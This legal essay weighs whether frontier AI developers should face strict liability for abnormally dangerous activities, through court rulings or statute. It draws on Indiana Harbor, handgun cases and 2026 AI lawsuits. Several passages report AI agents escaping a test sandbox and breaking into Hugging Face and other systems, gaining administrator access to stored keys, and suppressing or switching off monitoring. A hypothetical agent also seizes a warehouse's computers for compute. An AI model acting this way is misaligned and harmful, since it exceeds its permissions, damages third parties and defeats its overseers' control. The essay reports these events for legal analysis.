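# Strict Liability for Frontier AI: Judicial Extension or Statutory Enactment

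## Strict liability and the two ways to apply it to frontier AI

Strict liability requires whoever causes a harm to pay for it, however careful they were. It is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Most American tort claims instead rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a contractor who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's cracked foundation even if the crew made no mistake, while a trucking company whose truck cracks the same foundation generally pays only if someone was careless.

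Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are for most purposes liable only if they are negligent, like the trucking company. Some lawyers and legislators want to hold them strictly liable, like the blaster. The idea predates 2026 but became more urgent that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, Porcaro (2026) pointed out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the debate over the incident had skipped the basic question of who should pay when a model causes harm.

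Judges could extend strict liability to frontier AI by adding it to the short list of "abnormally dangerous activities", for which courts already impose strict liability. Legislators could impose strict liability by statute.

### One accident, three claims

Suppose a developer rents out an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. A software firm tells the agent to speed up a slow database. The agent runs short of computing power, breaks into a cold-storage warehouse's network and takes over its computers, one of which controls the ammonia in the refrigeration system. Ammonia escapes, and a woman who lives next door spends three weeks in the hospital with burned lungs. She sues the developer, though she has never dealt with it. The developer had tested the agent for months before release, using the best known methods, and had never seen it do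 anything like this.

In negligence, the neighbor must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. Breach is the hard part to prove. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the usual inquiry, which considers how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be, and how burdensome the missing safeguard would have been. So she has to name a safeguard, such as another round of tests or a block on connections to strangers' networks. She then has to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have used it and that it would have stopped the break-in, and on these facts she would probably fail.

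Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls a higher bar, especially while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are unsettled. In the same article, Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful for plaintiffs. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the software. It is unclear whether a court would draw the same inference from an AI agent's break-in. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, courts should let the plaintiff reach the jury without further proof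 of carelessness. That he has to argue for this suggests that plaintiffs cannot count on it today.

The federal hacking statute would not help her much either. It requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's interviews with legal experts. One of them, Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable.

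Her second possible claim is product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. Lawyers call this "strict" as well, which causes confusion. The neighbor would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but she would have to prove that the agent is a product, that the developer supplied it commercially, that it was defective when it left the developer's hands, and that the defect injured her. For a model, the defect will usually lie in the design or in missing warnings. In many states, a plaintiff proves a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and the evidence for that closely resembles evidence of negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful-death suit in June, lists design defect and failure to warn under both strict product liability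 and negligence.

Whether an AI model counts as a product is still in dispute. In 2025 a federal judge let a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward with product liability among its claims, but the ruling did not decide the outcome. The neighbor's claim would be harder if the agent had escaped during an internal test, before the developer had sold it to anyone, because she would struggle to point to a sale. Ramakrishnan counts internal use among the gaps in product liability, along with open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that others can run and modify it.

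The third claim is strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, for which the months of testing are irrelevant. The neighbor must show that the developer was carrying on such an activity, that the activity caused her injury, and that the injury is of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The judge, not the jury, decides whether the activity qualifies. Nearly the whole dispute is therefore about that legal question, and if she loses on it, she is left with negligence and product liability.

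Even if she wins on that issue, she still has to prove causation. The developer may argue that the warehouse left its refrigeration controls open to the internet, or that the software firm gave the agent more access than it needed. Porcaro suggests that courts might hold a model's hosting provider and its user jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full damages from either one, and the two would have to divide the amount between themselves.

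The claim also covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, which is a major limit for software. If the agent had copied the warehouse's customer records and left the ammonia alone, the traditional doctrine would not cover the customers' loss. Porcaro, who favors strict liability, concedes this limit and hopes that courts will extend the rule, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical damage.

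### The two Restatement tests

Judges usually start from a Restatement, a summary of common-law rules, when deciding whether an activity qualifies. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes the Restatements. Courts often follow them but are not required to.

The rule on dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbor's coal mine. The judges held the mill owner liable without proof of fault because someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at his own risk. Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that a lawyer could use the same reasoning against a developer that loses control of a model in a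 sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it.

The Institute's first Restatement, from the 1930s, used the word "ultrahazardous" and made anyone who stored explosives liable for the damage. The second, from 1977, replaced the automatic rule for explosives with a list of factors for judges to consider, as the Alaska Supreme Court describes in an explosives case on Justia. The second Restatement also changed the term to "abnormally dangerous", but some lawyers kept the old word, including the committee that drafts jury instructions for the Illinois Courts. The two terms now mean much the same thing.

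Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts has six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, quotes in full and applies to AI. A judge considers:

1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
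4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it goes on;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor is normally enough, but a plaintiff does not have to win on all six. Two judges can weigh the factors differently for the same activity and reach opposite results without either misreading the test.

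In section 20 of the Restatement (Third), the Institute cut the list to two conditions and required both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a torts class outline, reproduces the text of the section.

"Everyone involved" includes people other than the defendant. In the ammonia case, a judge would ask whether the danger remains when the developer, the software firm and the warehouse are all reasonably careful, and the developer will argue that decent security at the warehouse would have kept the agent out. The activity must also not be in common usage. Driving is the standard example of a dangerous activity that escapes strict liability because so many people do it. Desai calls this requirement a hitch for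 claims about AI, though he thinks lawyers could get past it for systems that most people cannot obtain. Henson would drop both the common-usage requirement and the factor about place in AI cases, but she developed her argument using a hospital tool that wrongly ranked white patients ahead of Black patients for extra care, which is quite different from a frontier model.

The biggest difference between the tests is section 520's sixth factor, the activity's value, which the Institute deliberately left out of the newer section 20. A developer could therefore defeat the claim under section 520, but not under section 20, simply by pointing to the medicines and software that its models help to produce. Calo predicted that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, "at least if they see AI as socially ...", and section 520 allows a judge who holds that view to weigh AI's usefulness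 against imposing strict liability.

### A judge after the harm, or a legislature before it

Judges make common law by deciding cases and following earlier decisions, while legislatures enact statutes. American tort law is mostly state common law, so each state's highest court can decide which activities are abnormally dangerous there, unless the legislature overrides it.

*Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reprints, is a good example of the judicial route. The Dyers blamed a contractor's blasting for damage to their property, and a lower court ruled against them without a trial. On appeal, they asked Maine's highest court to adopt strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and it adopted the rule from the second Restatement. The court sent the case back without ruling that the contractor was liable, because the parties disagreed about whether the blasting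 had caused the damage.

Strict liability was easy to extend to blasting because most other states had already done so. Courts have been less willing to extend it to new activities. A Maryland appeals court declined to apply it to pile driving in a case brought by a plaintiff whose property was damaged during construction at Baltimore's Inner Harbor. In 1990, a federal appeals court had also refused to extend it to a company that shipped a toxic chemical by rail through a metropolitan area.

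If the neighbor in the ammonia case took this route, she would need an injury, a lawyer willing to finance a novel claim, and probably an appeal. A ruling in her favor would bind courts in only one state, and it would apply to what the developer had already done, even though no court had announced the rule when the developer released the agent. If the developer settled, as defendants with a bad case often do, the court would not rule on the question.

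A legislature can act before anyone gets hurt. It can define the covered developers by computing power, cost or capability, so that judges don't have to weigh six factors. It can also cap damages, require insurance, or extend liability to financial loss, which the common-law doctrine excludes. Under such a statute, the neighbor would have to show that the agent fell within the definition and that it caused her injury. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill in Congress would make developers liable for harm even when they took reasonable care, and state legislators have introduced bills with a similar aim. But any bill needs enough votes to pass, and federal law may preempt, or displace, a state statute.

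The two routes can influence each other. Porcaro sees the common-law doctrine as a ready model for state legislators, and a legislature that dislikes a rule its courts have adopted can repeal it for future cases.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have held that developing or running frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, and no state appears to have enacted strict liability for frontier developers. In Congress, Trahan's proposal was still a draft in October. People injured by a frontier model therefore have to rely mainly on negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law.

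There is only indirect evidence that no court has ruled on the ultrahazardous argument and that no state has enacted a strict liability statute for frontier AI. In July Porcaro called it "a matter of time" before someone tried the argument in court, and in mid-November Desai still described it as something an attorney could pursue. Neither would probably have written that after a ruling. The claim about state statutes is less certain, because national commentators could miss a law that one state passed with little notice.

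The large public lawsuits of 2026 have relied on other legal theories. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in June, uses the state's deceptive-practices statute and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, makes unfair competition and nuisance claims over the Hugging Face attack. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The absence of strict liability from the captions of the two California suits is not very significant, because those plaintiffs want court orders and, in the state's case, penalties, whereas strict liability is mostly a way for an injured person to get compensation.

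California's lawyers allege that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which is in substance an accusation of carelessness. The nonprofits allege that developers have no reliable method of controlling their systems. To meet the first condition of section 20, a plaintiff would need to prove something close to the nonprofits' version, because negligence law can already handle a risk that better oversight would have removed.

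## How courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous

The plaintiff's lawyer must plead that an activity was abnormally dangerous and identify the activity. A judge then decides whether it qualifies. In federal court, the judge must also predict how the state's highest court would rule. These requirements tend to favor the defendant. The best illustration is *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*, a 1990 tank-car case in which a federal appeals court refused to extend the doctrine. Torts teachers around the country assign the opinion, according to *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007).

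### The leak at Blue Island

On January 2, 1979, the chemical maker American Cyanamid loaded about 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and poisonous liquid used to make acrylic fibers, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. The car was bound for another Cyanamid plant in New Jersey. A week later, it was in the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad's freight yard at Blue Island, outside Chicago, waiting for a different railroad to collect it, when two yard workers saw liquid running out of the bottom. Others climbed on top, found the outlet valve open and some of its nuts and bolts missing, and stopped the leak with half a turn of the wheel.

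By then between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons had escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. The groundwater under the yard tested at 8,000 parts per million of acrylonitrile, and the state's environmental agency considered anything over 10 highly unsafe. Illinois ordered the railroad to clean up. The work cost $981,022.75, and the railroad sued Cyanamid to recover the money.

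### Pleading the claim

In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.*, the railroad pleaded both negligence and strict liability. Plaintiffs usually do, in case the judge dismisses the strict liability count. But evidence of negligence can weaken the argument for strict liability. A loose valve is good evidence of negligence, and it also suggests that a careful company would have had no leak, which counts against strict liability under the third factor of section 520. The trial judge, Moran (1987), openly wondered why the railroad had not asked him to rule on negligence, where its case looked very solid.

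The railroad also wanted to define the activity as transporting acrylonitrile in a defective tank car. Moran rejected that definition. An Illinois appeals court had held the year before, in a case about a school trampoline, that an activity must be "dangerous in its normal or nondefective state", so a plaintiff cannot make an activity abnormally dangerous by including the defendant's mistake in its definition. The neighbor in the ammonia case would likewise want to define the activity as "running an AI agent with no block on strangers' networks", but a judge who followed Moran would define it as "running AI agents", which includes much harmless and useful work.

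### One ruling for a whole industry

Both federal courts in the case treated whether the activity was abnormally dangerous as a question of law, so a judge could not limit the ruling to one plaintiff. If shipping acrylonitrile through Chicago is abnormally dangerous, it is abnormally dangerous for every company that does it, and railroads carry many chemicals that are just as hazardous or worse. Refusing the classification looks like the smaller step because the plaintiff can still sue for negligence.

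Appeals courts review questions of law afresh, so a plaintiff who has persuaded a trial judge that an activity is abnormally dangerous must also persuade the appeals judges. A jury's finding that a company was careless is much harder to overturn. But a judge who accepts the classification can sometimes decide liability without a trial, as Moran did, to the plaintiff's advantage, because nobody has to weigh the company's conduct.

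### Federal judges and state law

Many large tort suits end up in federal court because the two sides come from different states. Federal judges have no power to make state tort law, so they have to predict what the state's highest court would decide. When that court has not ruled on the question, the safest prediction is usually that the law will stay as it is. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Indiana Harbor*, said in a 1994 case about a cigarette lighter that a court choosing between a reading of Illinois law that reasonably limits liability and one that greatly expands it should choose the first.

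A federal court can sometimes avoid guessing by certifying the question, which means sending it to the state's highest court for an answer. California's Supreme Court accepts such questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial courts, and it may decline them. A plaintiff with a novel claim under California law could lose in the trial court and spend a year or more on appeal before any court could certify the question. In *Indiana Harbor*, the two federal courts had no answer from Illinois to rely on. Both assumed that the Illinois Supreme Court would follow section 520, as Sykes explains, but they disagreed about what that section required.

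Plaintiffs can often keep an AI case out of federal court by suing in the state courts of the developer's home state. A defendant sued there generally cannot move the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff comes from elsewhere. OpenAI has its principal place of business in San Francisco, and several of the suits against it are in San Francisco Superior Court. An appeal from that court can eventually reach the California Supreme Court, the only court free to change California's rule.

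### The 1987 ruling and the reversal

Moran ruled for the railroad in June 1987 and gave the most weight to location. He explained that calling a location "inappropriate" under section 520 means that an accident there would do substantially more harm than the same accident elsewhere, not that using the location is wrong. The Blue Island yard adjoined a residential area.

Cyanamid answered that shipping acrylonitrile was a matter of common usage because millions of gallons travel safely every year. Judge Moran counted the people who take part in an activity instead of the number of trips, and very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile. Cyanamid then came close to admitting negligence by arguing that reasonable care would have prevented this spill. Moran replied that a company cannot escape strict liability by proving that it was careless. He asked whether careful shipping would still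 be risky, and he thought it would, since trains derail because of hidden defects and freak weather.

In October 1990, Judge Richard Posner wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion reversing the trial judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). He began with the third of the six factors, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Negligence is the ordinary rule, he reasoned, and it works well when people can avoid accidents by being careful. When care isn't enough, the only way to have fewer accidents is to move the activity, change it or do less of it. In his view, strict liability gives a company a reason to consider those options that negligence does not, because the company must pay for accidents even when it was careful.

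Judge Richard Posner's model case for strict liability was Guille v. Swan (1822). A balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd that rushed in to help trampled the crop. The balloonist had to pay for the damage. Ballooning was then too primitive for care to make much difference.

Posner thought the tank car was different. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a sound tank. The leak "was caused by carelessness", whether by Cyanamid, the car's owner, the railroad that had hauled it, or even the plaintiff. If companies maintain their tank cars carefully, the danger of a spill is negligible, so negligence law can deal with the risk.

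Posner also insisted that strict liability depends on the activity, not the substance. The railroad had never argued that making acrylonitrile was abnormally dangerous, only that sending it by rail through a metropolitan area was, and Cyanamid, the shipper, had not operated the train. Courts generally exempt railroads from strict liability for hazardous cargo because the law requires them to accept it. Posner saw no good reason to impose that liability on the shipper instead, since a shipper was unlikely to learn enough about railroads to pick the safest route. He conceded that Cyanamid was more involved than most shippers because it had leased, maintained and loaded the car, but the railroad had not based its argument on that.

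Sending the chemical around Chicago might not have been safer. The hubs of the American rail network are all in metropolitan areas, so avoiding them would often mean a longer trip or worse track, which would make an accident more likely. The judge suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place, and compared living next to the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare. Nearly twelve years after the leak, the appeals court sent the case back for the railroad to pursue its negligence claim.

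### What the critics say

Sykes, an economically minded law professor, thinks that Cyanamid deserved to win but that the opinion rests on weak foundations. He mainly criticizes section 520 itself, because modern economics gives little support to its criteria for choosing strict liability. He writes that it is generally hard to tell from theory alone whether strict liability or negligence is the better rule. He adds that Posner asked whether the neighbors should have lived elsewhere but never settled whether they or the shippers were better placed to change their behavior.

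Sykes would have preferred to dismiss the claim because the railroad had assumed the risk. The railroad was in the same business as Cyanamid, belonged to the same chain of contracts, and collected a fee for letting these cars use its tracks. Moran had rejected that argument. The reason the railroad lost matters a good deal for AI. If it lost because it had joined in the activity, the case is a weak precedent against a stranger like the woman next to the warehouse, but if it lost because care would have prevented the leak, the precedent applies to her too.

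*Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*, a 2023 essay in the *Connecticut Law Review*, is much harsher, arguing that Posner's reasoning is deeply flawed and is to blame for courts now avoiding the doctrine. Under his approach, strict liability should rarely replace negligence, even when a business imposes high risks on outsiders, and later judges have followed him by declining to classify activities as abnormally dangerous at all. Most torts casebooks include the opinion, so new lawyers learn the doctrine from a case in which the court refused to apply it. It is hard to say how much of the later refusal is due to Posner. Sykes considers the result consistent with a wider resistance to strict liability in modern American courts.

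### Courts that did extend the doctrine

Several state supreme courts have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from its truck in Olympia, and a teenager died when her car ran into the spill and the gasoline caught fire. The Washington Supreme Court held that hauling gasoline this way was abnormally dangerous, partly because a gasoline explosion tends to destroy the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove negligence. Posner distinguished *Siegler* on this ground, since the leak at Blue Island had left the valve intact for inspection.

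The same court extended the doctrine to aerial crop spraying in *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977). Pesticide from a helicopter had drifted onto an organic farm, and its owners could no longer sell their crop as organic. Spraying was widespread in the Yakima Valley, but few people did it, so the court did not consider it common usage. The organic farmers also got nothing from the spraying, while the defendants profited from it.

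In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), the Washington Supreme Court extended strict liability to public fireworks displays after a shell went off near the crowd at a Fourth of July show. It did so even though it accepted that a fairground is a proper place for fireworks and that people value them. As in *Siegler*, the explosion had destroyed the evidence of what went wrong.

In *State v. Ventron* (1983), New Jersey's highest court held that disposing of toxic waste is abnormally dangerous. Mercury waste from a processing plant had polluted a creek and the surrounding land over several decades.

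In the three Washington cases, either some danger remained however careful the defendant was, or the accident had made carelessness very hard to prove. The victims were also outsiders or, at most, spectators. *Ventron* fits this pattern less well, because a company can often store its waste safely, and the court seems to have cared more about making polluters bear the cost of pollution. But all four decisions came from a state's highest court interpreting its own state's law, so the judges didn't have to predict how another court would read that law.

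Even a court willing to find some activities abnormally dangerous makes fine distinctions. Moran cites two decisions by Oregon's highest court, which in 1970 treated storing large amounts of natural gas in a city as abnormally dangerous but in 1977 refused to say the same of storing gasoline at a service station with several others nearby.

Nobody seems to publish a current figure for how often plaintiffs win claims that an activity is abnormally dangerous. The usual starting point is Gerald Boston's 1999 survey in the *San Diego Law Review*, subtitled "The Negligence Barrier", which describes courts rejecting these claims when negligence law seems able to handle the risk. Counting published opinions would not give a true success rate, because it would miss the cases that settled.

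### What plaintiffs have pleaded against AI developers

No plaintiff appears to have alleged an abnormally dangerous activity in a suit against a frontier developer. The closest case on its facts is the suit California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026). Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later, and it disclosed the attack on July 21.

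The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other targets the state names, including the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its own passwords and keys.

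Bonta's first claim is public nuisance, which governments use against conduct that endangers the public. In the second, for unfair competition, he accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its testing. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. An injured person who brought a strict liability claim on the same facts would also face the physical-harm limit, since the state mostly describes intrusion into computers and data.

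The facts would still help someone with a physical injury, though Posner and Moran would use them differently. A judge who followed Posner could take the state's account of a foreseeable attack as a sign that better containment would have prevented it, and apply negligence instead of strict liability. Moran would ask whether testing such models stays dangerous when the tester is careful. Eighty losses of control are some evidence that it does, but they all come from one company, and the parties dispute whether that company was careful.

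OpenAI's reply could also help either side. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, that helps OpenAI because it suggests that the company did no worse than its peers. In a strict liability case, the plaintiff might quote the same statement to show that the danger is inherent in the activity. Hawthorne, a practicing lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for the whole industry if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties.

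*Siegler* could also help such a plaintiff if an agent had erased the record of its own break-in, because the plaintiff would then have much the same difficulty proving negligence as the family in *Siegler*. Computer logs normally survive an accident better than a gasoline truck does, but OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Posner's doubts about suing the shipper would have less force in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built and ran the agents. In the ammonia case a customer ran the agent, so the developer would look more like Cyanamid.

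The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November use language closest to that of abnormal danger. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers, and want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any more models. Their complaint, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), collects statements that an injured plaintiff could use to argue the first two factors of section 520. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its share-offering papers that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Such statements mostly concern future systems, but a judge would want to know about the model that caused the injury.

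People who say that a chatbot injured them have sued for product liability and negligence. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and the wrongful-death suit *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) both combine these claims. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is a stalking victim who was not the chatbot's user, which puts her closer to the neighbor's position. She also claims negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person unfit to have it, but she does not bring a claim for abnormally dangerous activity.

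PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists "strict liability" among the ten counts in Florida's suit but does not specify the kind. The count is probably product liability, because the Florida Attorney General calls ChatGPT a product and describes OpenAI as designing, marketing and distributing it.

This choice makes sense for chatbot injuries. Florida alone has millions of ChatGPT users, and a judge would have little difficulty finding that chatting with an AI model is common usage. A plaintiff pleading abnormal danger would do better to define the activity as training or testing frontier models. Only a few companies do that, and both Moran and the *Langan* court considered how many people engage in an activity.

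### Rulings that treat chatbots as products

The rulings that plaintiffs have won so far do not address whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In 2025 the judge let her product liability claims proceed, but only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas and words the chatbot produced. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

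Older decisions on online businesses offer limited support for strict liability for AI. California judges have held Amazon strictly liable for goods sold through its site, including a laptop battery that exploded. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) attributes those rulings to Amazon's role in distributing physical goods, not to its software.

Rulings that AI models are products might even hurt the neighbor's claim for an abnormally dangerous activity. A judge who reasoned like Posner could conclude that negligence and product liability together already cover the harm, so courts need not add frontier AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

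## Why courts rejected strict liability for handgun makers

In *Indiana Harbor*, a chemical leaked by accident. In the 1980s and 1990s, victims of gun crime brought claims that are closer to the case of an AI developer whose customer misuses its model. They argued that selling handguns to the public is itself an ultrahazardous activity, so the maker should pay when a criminal shoots someone, even if the gun works as designed. Nearly every court that heard this argument rejected it.

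Victims tried this theory because their other options had failed. The shooter usually had no money to pay damages. Product liability requires a defect, and these guns had none. Negligence requires carelessness, and the victims' lawyers in one Illinois case conceded that the maker could keep its guns from dangerous people only by no longer selling them.

### The judge who let a claim go forward

In April 1981, Willie Watson kidnapped and murdered Kathy Newman, a medical student in New Orleans, with a snub-nosed .38. Her mother, Judie Richman, sued Charter Arms, the gun's alleged maker. In *Richman v. Charter Arms Corp.* (1983), Judge Mentz of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana rejected Richman's product liability claim but refused to dismiss her ultrahazardous-activity claim before trial.

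Mentz applied the six factors of section 520. Richman had defined the activity as marketing handguns to the general public, so no amount of care could make it much safer. Selling only to police forces and sporting clubs would be a different activity. On common usage, Mentz compared handguns with cars, liquor and table knives, which many people use on an ordinary day, whereas few people use a handgun except in an emergency or a crime.

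Strict liability normally falls on the person who uses a dangerous thing, such as a pile driver, not on its manufacturer. Mentz thought handguns justified a different rule. A construction company can usually pay for the damage it does, so its victims lose little by being unable to sue the machine's maker, but criminals can rarely pay for the harm they do. If gun makers were liable, they could raise their prices, and gun buyers would bear the cost instead of the victims.

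The ruling was narrow. Mentz said that Charter Arms would probably win if it could show that handgun use was common or that its sales did significantly more good than harm. An appeals court reversed the ruling within two years.

### Selling a gun and firing one

Most courts that rejected the claim said the dangerous activity is using a gun, not making or selling it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Martin v. Harrington and Richardson, Inc.* (1984), two brothers had killed one man and wounded another with a handgun that the maker had apparently sold in the 1930s. The panel, which included Judge Posner, accepted that a strict liability claim over the use of a handgun would fit Illinois law. But it reasoned that if selling a gun also counted as an ultrahazardous activity, plaintiffs could avoid the rule that a seller is strictly liable only for a defective product. Makers of knives, drugs, alcohol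 and tobacco would then also have to insure the public against harm from their products.

The Seventh Circuit was predicting Illinois law, and an Illinois appeals court soon agreed in *Riordan v. International Armament Corp.* (1985) that the use of a handgun, not its manufacture or sale, is ultrahazardous. In a law review comment on a later Maryland case, *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.*, Knoerzer (1986) explains that the Illinois judges thought holding the maker liable would stretch the doctrine beyond its accepted meaning.

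Tanya Copier's lawyers again sought strict liability for a handgun maker in Utah in the 1990s. Her former husband had shot her with a Smith & Wesson .38, which left her paraplegic, and she died while the suit was pending. The lawyers argued that handguns exist to injure or kill people, and that some of them are statistically certain to do so. The Tenth Circuit rejected the claim in *Copier v. Smith & Wesson Corp.* (1998), finding that none of the six factors for an ultrahazardous activity applied to manufacturing a gun. Utah's precedent on blasting dealt with people who set off dynamite, not with its manufacturers. The court added that Copier's reasoning would also make brewing and distilling ultrahazardous.

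Several scholars disagreed with the courts. Andrew Smith, in a 1987 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argued that the economics of handgun injuries supports treating the manufacture of handguns as abnormally dangerous. Copier's lawyers cited his comment and similar articles. The Tenth Circuit replied only that the articles did not show that Utah's courts would adopt Copier's theory, and it did not dispute the economics.

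### The crime in between

Courts' second reason for refusing was that a criminal had come between the sale and the injury. The Seventh Circuit held that criminal misuse is not a foreseeable consequence of making guns. This is hard to accept as fact, because a company that sells many handguns can be fairly sure that criminals will use some of them. Mentz had cited a Justice Department estimate of 22,000 handgun deaths a year, about half of them suspected suicides.

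The Fifth Circuit made a better version of the argument in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985), which reversed Mentz. The court heard Richman's case together with that of Joseph Perkins, a patron who lost the use of his legs when another man opened fire in a crowded Louisiana bar. It first asked the Louisiana Supreme Court whether marketing handguns was ultrahazardous, but that court declined to answer.

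Left to work out the law themselves, the federal judges found three limits in Louisiana's cases:

- The activity must relate to land or buildings.
- The activity must cause the injury directly, and the defendant must be the one carrying it on.
- The activity must be able to cause the injury without misconduct by a third party.

The third limit applies even when the misconduct is foreseeable. Louisiana's highest court had already refused to classify electric power lines as ultrahazardous, because injuries from them almost always involve someone's misconduct. All three limits excluded handgun marketing from the ultrahazardous category.

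Under section 522 of the second Restatement of Torts, a defendant remains strictly liable when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct unexpectedly causes the harm. The American Law Institute expressly took no position on whether the defendant remains liable when the third person causes the harm on purpose.

In *Strickland v. Fowler* (1986), a Louisiana appeals court followed the federal ruling and rejected the claim, even though Strickland alleged that the shooting was accidental rather than criminal.

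### A doctrine about land

The land requirement goes back to the reservoir in *Rylands*. The Fifth Circuit derived it from articles of Louisiana's civil code on the duties of neighboring landowners, and held that the Restatement's six factors were not Louisiana law, so this part of the opinion is a poor guide to other states. The Tenth Circuit applied the six factors in Utah without asking whether Smith & Wesson's business involved land. In Washington, the gasoline in *Siegler* had spilled from a trailer on a public highway.

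### Leaving the decision to legislators

The judges also thought that the decision to impose strict liability belonged to legislatures, however "ultrahazardous" was defined. The trial judge in *Riordan* wrote that a legislature might choose to make sellers insure the public against their products, but that such a policy "ought not to be imposed by judicial decree". The Seventh Circuit quoted this with approval. Illinois allowed its citizens to own handguns, and the court believed that strict liability would in practice ban them by putting their makers out of business.

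The Fifth Circuit shared that fear and saw no clear limit to the theory. It might extend to makers of lead pipes and rolling pins, or make gun makers liable when a homeowner fired in self-defense. The judges were certain that a federal court applying Louisiana law should not make such a change, whether or not a state court could.

Judge Cudahy, who agreed with the result in the Seventh Circuit, doubted part of this argument. He wrote that gunshot injuries cost money whoever pays for them, and that strict liability would move the cost from victims to gun users through higher prices. He did not regard that as an attempt to drive handguns off the market. Mentz had similarly reasoned that Louisiana's legislators, by allowing handgun sales, had shown that they considered the sales reasonable but had not said who should pay for the injuries. Blasters, for example, have to pay for the damage they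 do even though blasting is legal.

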